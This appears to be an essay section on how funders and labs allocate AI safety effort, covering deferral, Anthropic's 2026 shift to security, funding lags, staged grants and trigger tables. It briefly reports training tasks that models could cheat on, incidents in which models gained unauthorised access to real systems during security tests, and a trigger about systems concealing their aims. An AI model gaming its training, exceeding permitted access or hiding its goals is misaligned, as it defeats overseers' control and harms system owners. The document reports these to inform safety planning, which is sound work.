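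Suppose a defence takes 20 researcher-years to build, and there is a 20% chance that the danger will ever become real. Building it now uses all 20. Waiting for a warning before building uses only four on average, if the warning always comes in time. If the warning comes too late half the time, waiting uses two on average but leaves a 10% chance of facing the danger with no defence. If the danger is catastrophic, saving 18 researcher-years would not be nearly worth that risk.

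A decision to defer also needs regular review, because the reasons for it can stop being true. In 2025, Shah and colleagues deferred work on *goal drift*, in which an AI system's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. They thought AI was still poor at the kind of learning this would require, but asked for continued monitoring of this ability. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Leading AI systems now solve most of the original puzzles. This doesn't show that the systems' goals will drift, but it removes one of the reasons for waiting.

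### Anthropic's move to security

A company can reassign people faster than most funders can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push that began in early April, when the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic had a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its use of AI agents had outgrown its ability to monitor them.

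Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training new models to helping with security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and security took priority over research where necessary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Fortune (2026) also dates the start of the move to April, but relies on the company's account.

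In the same month, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on changes to the environments in which its models learn by trial and error. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could cheat on, and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. The freeze slowed development, but what staff found directly changed what the company did next.

During the push, Anthropic concentrated on its own systems, and it concedes that it overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations run. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company had accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet.

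The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic began to review its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

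The April move is good evidence that a company can redirect many people before a public failure forces it to. It is weaker evidence that doing so made the company safer, because Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much risk the work removed or how much the lost research would have achieved. Other organisations may find the move hard to copy. Anthropic could take most of the people from product development, while a safety institute that wanted 20 more security engineers would have to hire them or stop other safety work.

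### How far money lags behind attention

Funders would have reason to act on weaker evidence if money usually arrived years after researchers became interested in a subject. According to a history of AI safety compiled in 2026, funding and research interest rarely arrive together. The history lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, totals individual grants and counts papers by keyword. By its estimate, interpretability receives about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict.

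That comparison can't measure a delay, because a ratio of two totals doesn't show which grew first. It also misses most of the money, because the grant total leaves out investment in startups and what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams. Some interpretability grants are probably counted under broader headings, such as support for the field as a whole.

The paper counts can also badly mislead a funder who treats them as a measure of interest in safety. The number of papers on training AI with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because the method became standard in the industry. A single decision can also dominate a year's funding. Most of the 2017 increase in one foundation's spending on technical safety came from a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

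Funding sometimes grows before research does. According to the history, funding for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and it grew before publications did. The history supports the claim that funding and research often grow at different times, but it gives no reliable figure for the lag. A funder can learn more by recording, for each grant, when staff first saw the need, when the money arrived and when the new researchers started work.

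### A review procedure

A workable procedure needs grants that can change course, warnings that lead to action, and money and people ready to respond.

Staged grants let a funder move effort elsewhere if early work shows that a method fails. Suppose a programme would take 100 researcher-years and has a 30% chance of removing 2 percentage points of risk, but otherwise removes nothing. The same effort spent elsewhere would remove 0.4 points. Committing to the whole programme removes 0.6 points on average. If the first 20 researcher-years reveal whether the method works, the funder can move the other 80 when it doesn't, which raises the average to about 0.82.

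This depends on a good early test. If the test missed half of the methods that work, a funder that always followed its results would remove only 0.57 points on average, less than if it had funded everything at the start. The funder would then do better to ignore a negative result. The first stage should therefore last until the work can produce informative results, even if that doesn't fit the funder's financial year.

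**Set triggers in advance.** A trigger is an observation that starts a response agreed beforehand. It applies to the whole division of effort, while a stopping condition applies to a single programme. These are possible examples:

| Pathway | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A trial shows that AI makes novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed, even at the low end of the interval | Expand pathogen defence |
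| Takeover | Two independent teams find that the same system conceals its aims | Expand work on controlling untrusted systems |
| Coup | A government plans to replace soldiers who could refuse orders with AI | Fund legal limits and outside audits |

The trigger has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 16, scores double every six months, and a defence takes 18 months to build. Scores will double three times in that time, so the trigger should be no higher than 2. If staff might take another six months to notice that scores have reached the trigger, it should be no higher than 1. Low triggers cause more false alarms, so the first response should be cheap, such as hiring a few specialists and drawing up a plan.

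One named person should also check whether each trigger has been met, every few months and after any serious incident elsewhere, because a failure at one company may already have happened unnoticed at another.

A funder may want to keep some money in reserve for unusually valuable opportunities. If there is a 10% chance that the danger will arrive before the reserve is spent, holding it is worthwhile only if there is at least a 6% chance of finding a use three times as valuable as an ordinary grant. The funder can limit the potential loss by keeping the reserve small and spending whatever remains at the annual review on the best ordinary grants. Without that deadline, staff may keep waiting for an emergency that seems important enough.

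Moving researchers between fields uses up working time, so short moves are harder to justify than long ones. Suppose a researcher needs six months to become useful in a new field and loses another three months on returning to the old one. A one-year move gives up 15 months of the old work for six months of the new, so the new work must be at least 2.5 times as valuable per month. For a three-year move, it only needs to be 1.3 times as valuable. These figures leave out the harm to students who lose a supervisor and to projects nobody else can finish.

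People whose skills transfer easily, such as software engineers and project managers, should therefore move first. Funders can also pay a few specialists to spend part of each year in a neighbouring field, so that they need less training if a trigger is met. The people running the annual review should ask specialists to change fields only if the new need is likely to last several years or is serious enough to justify the lost work.
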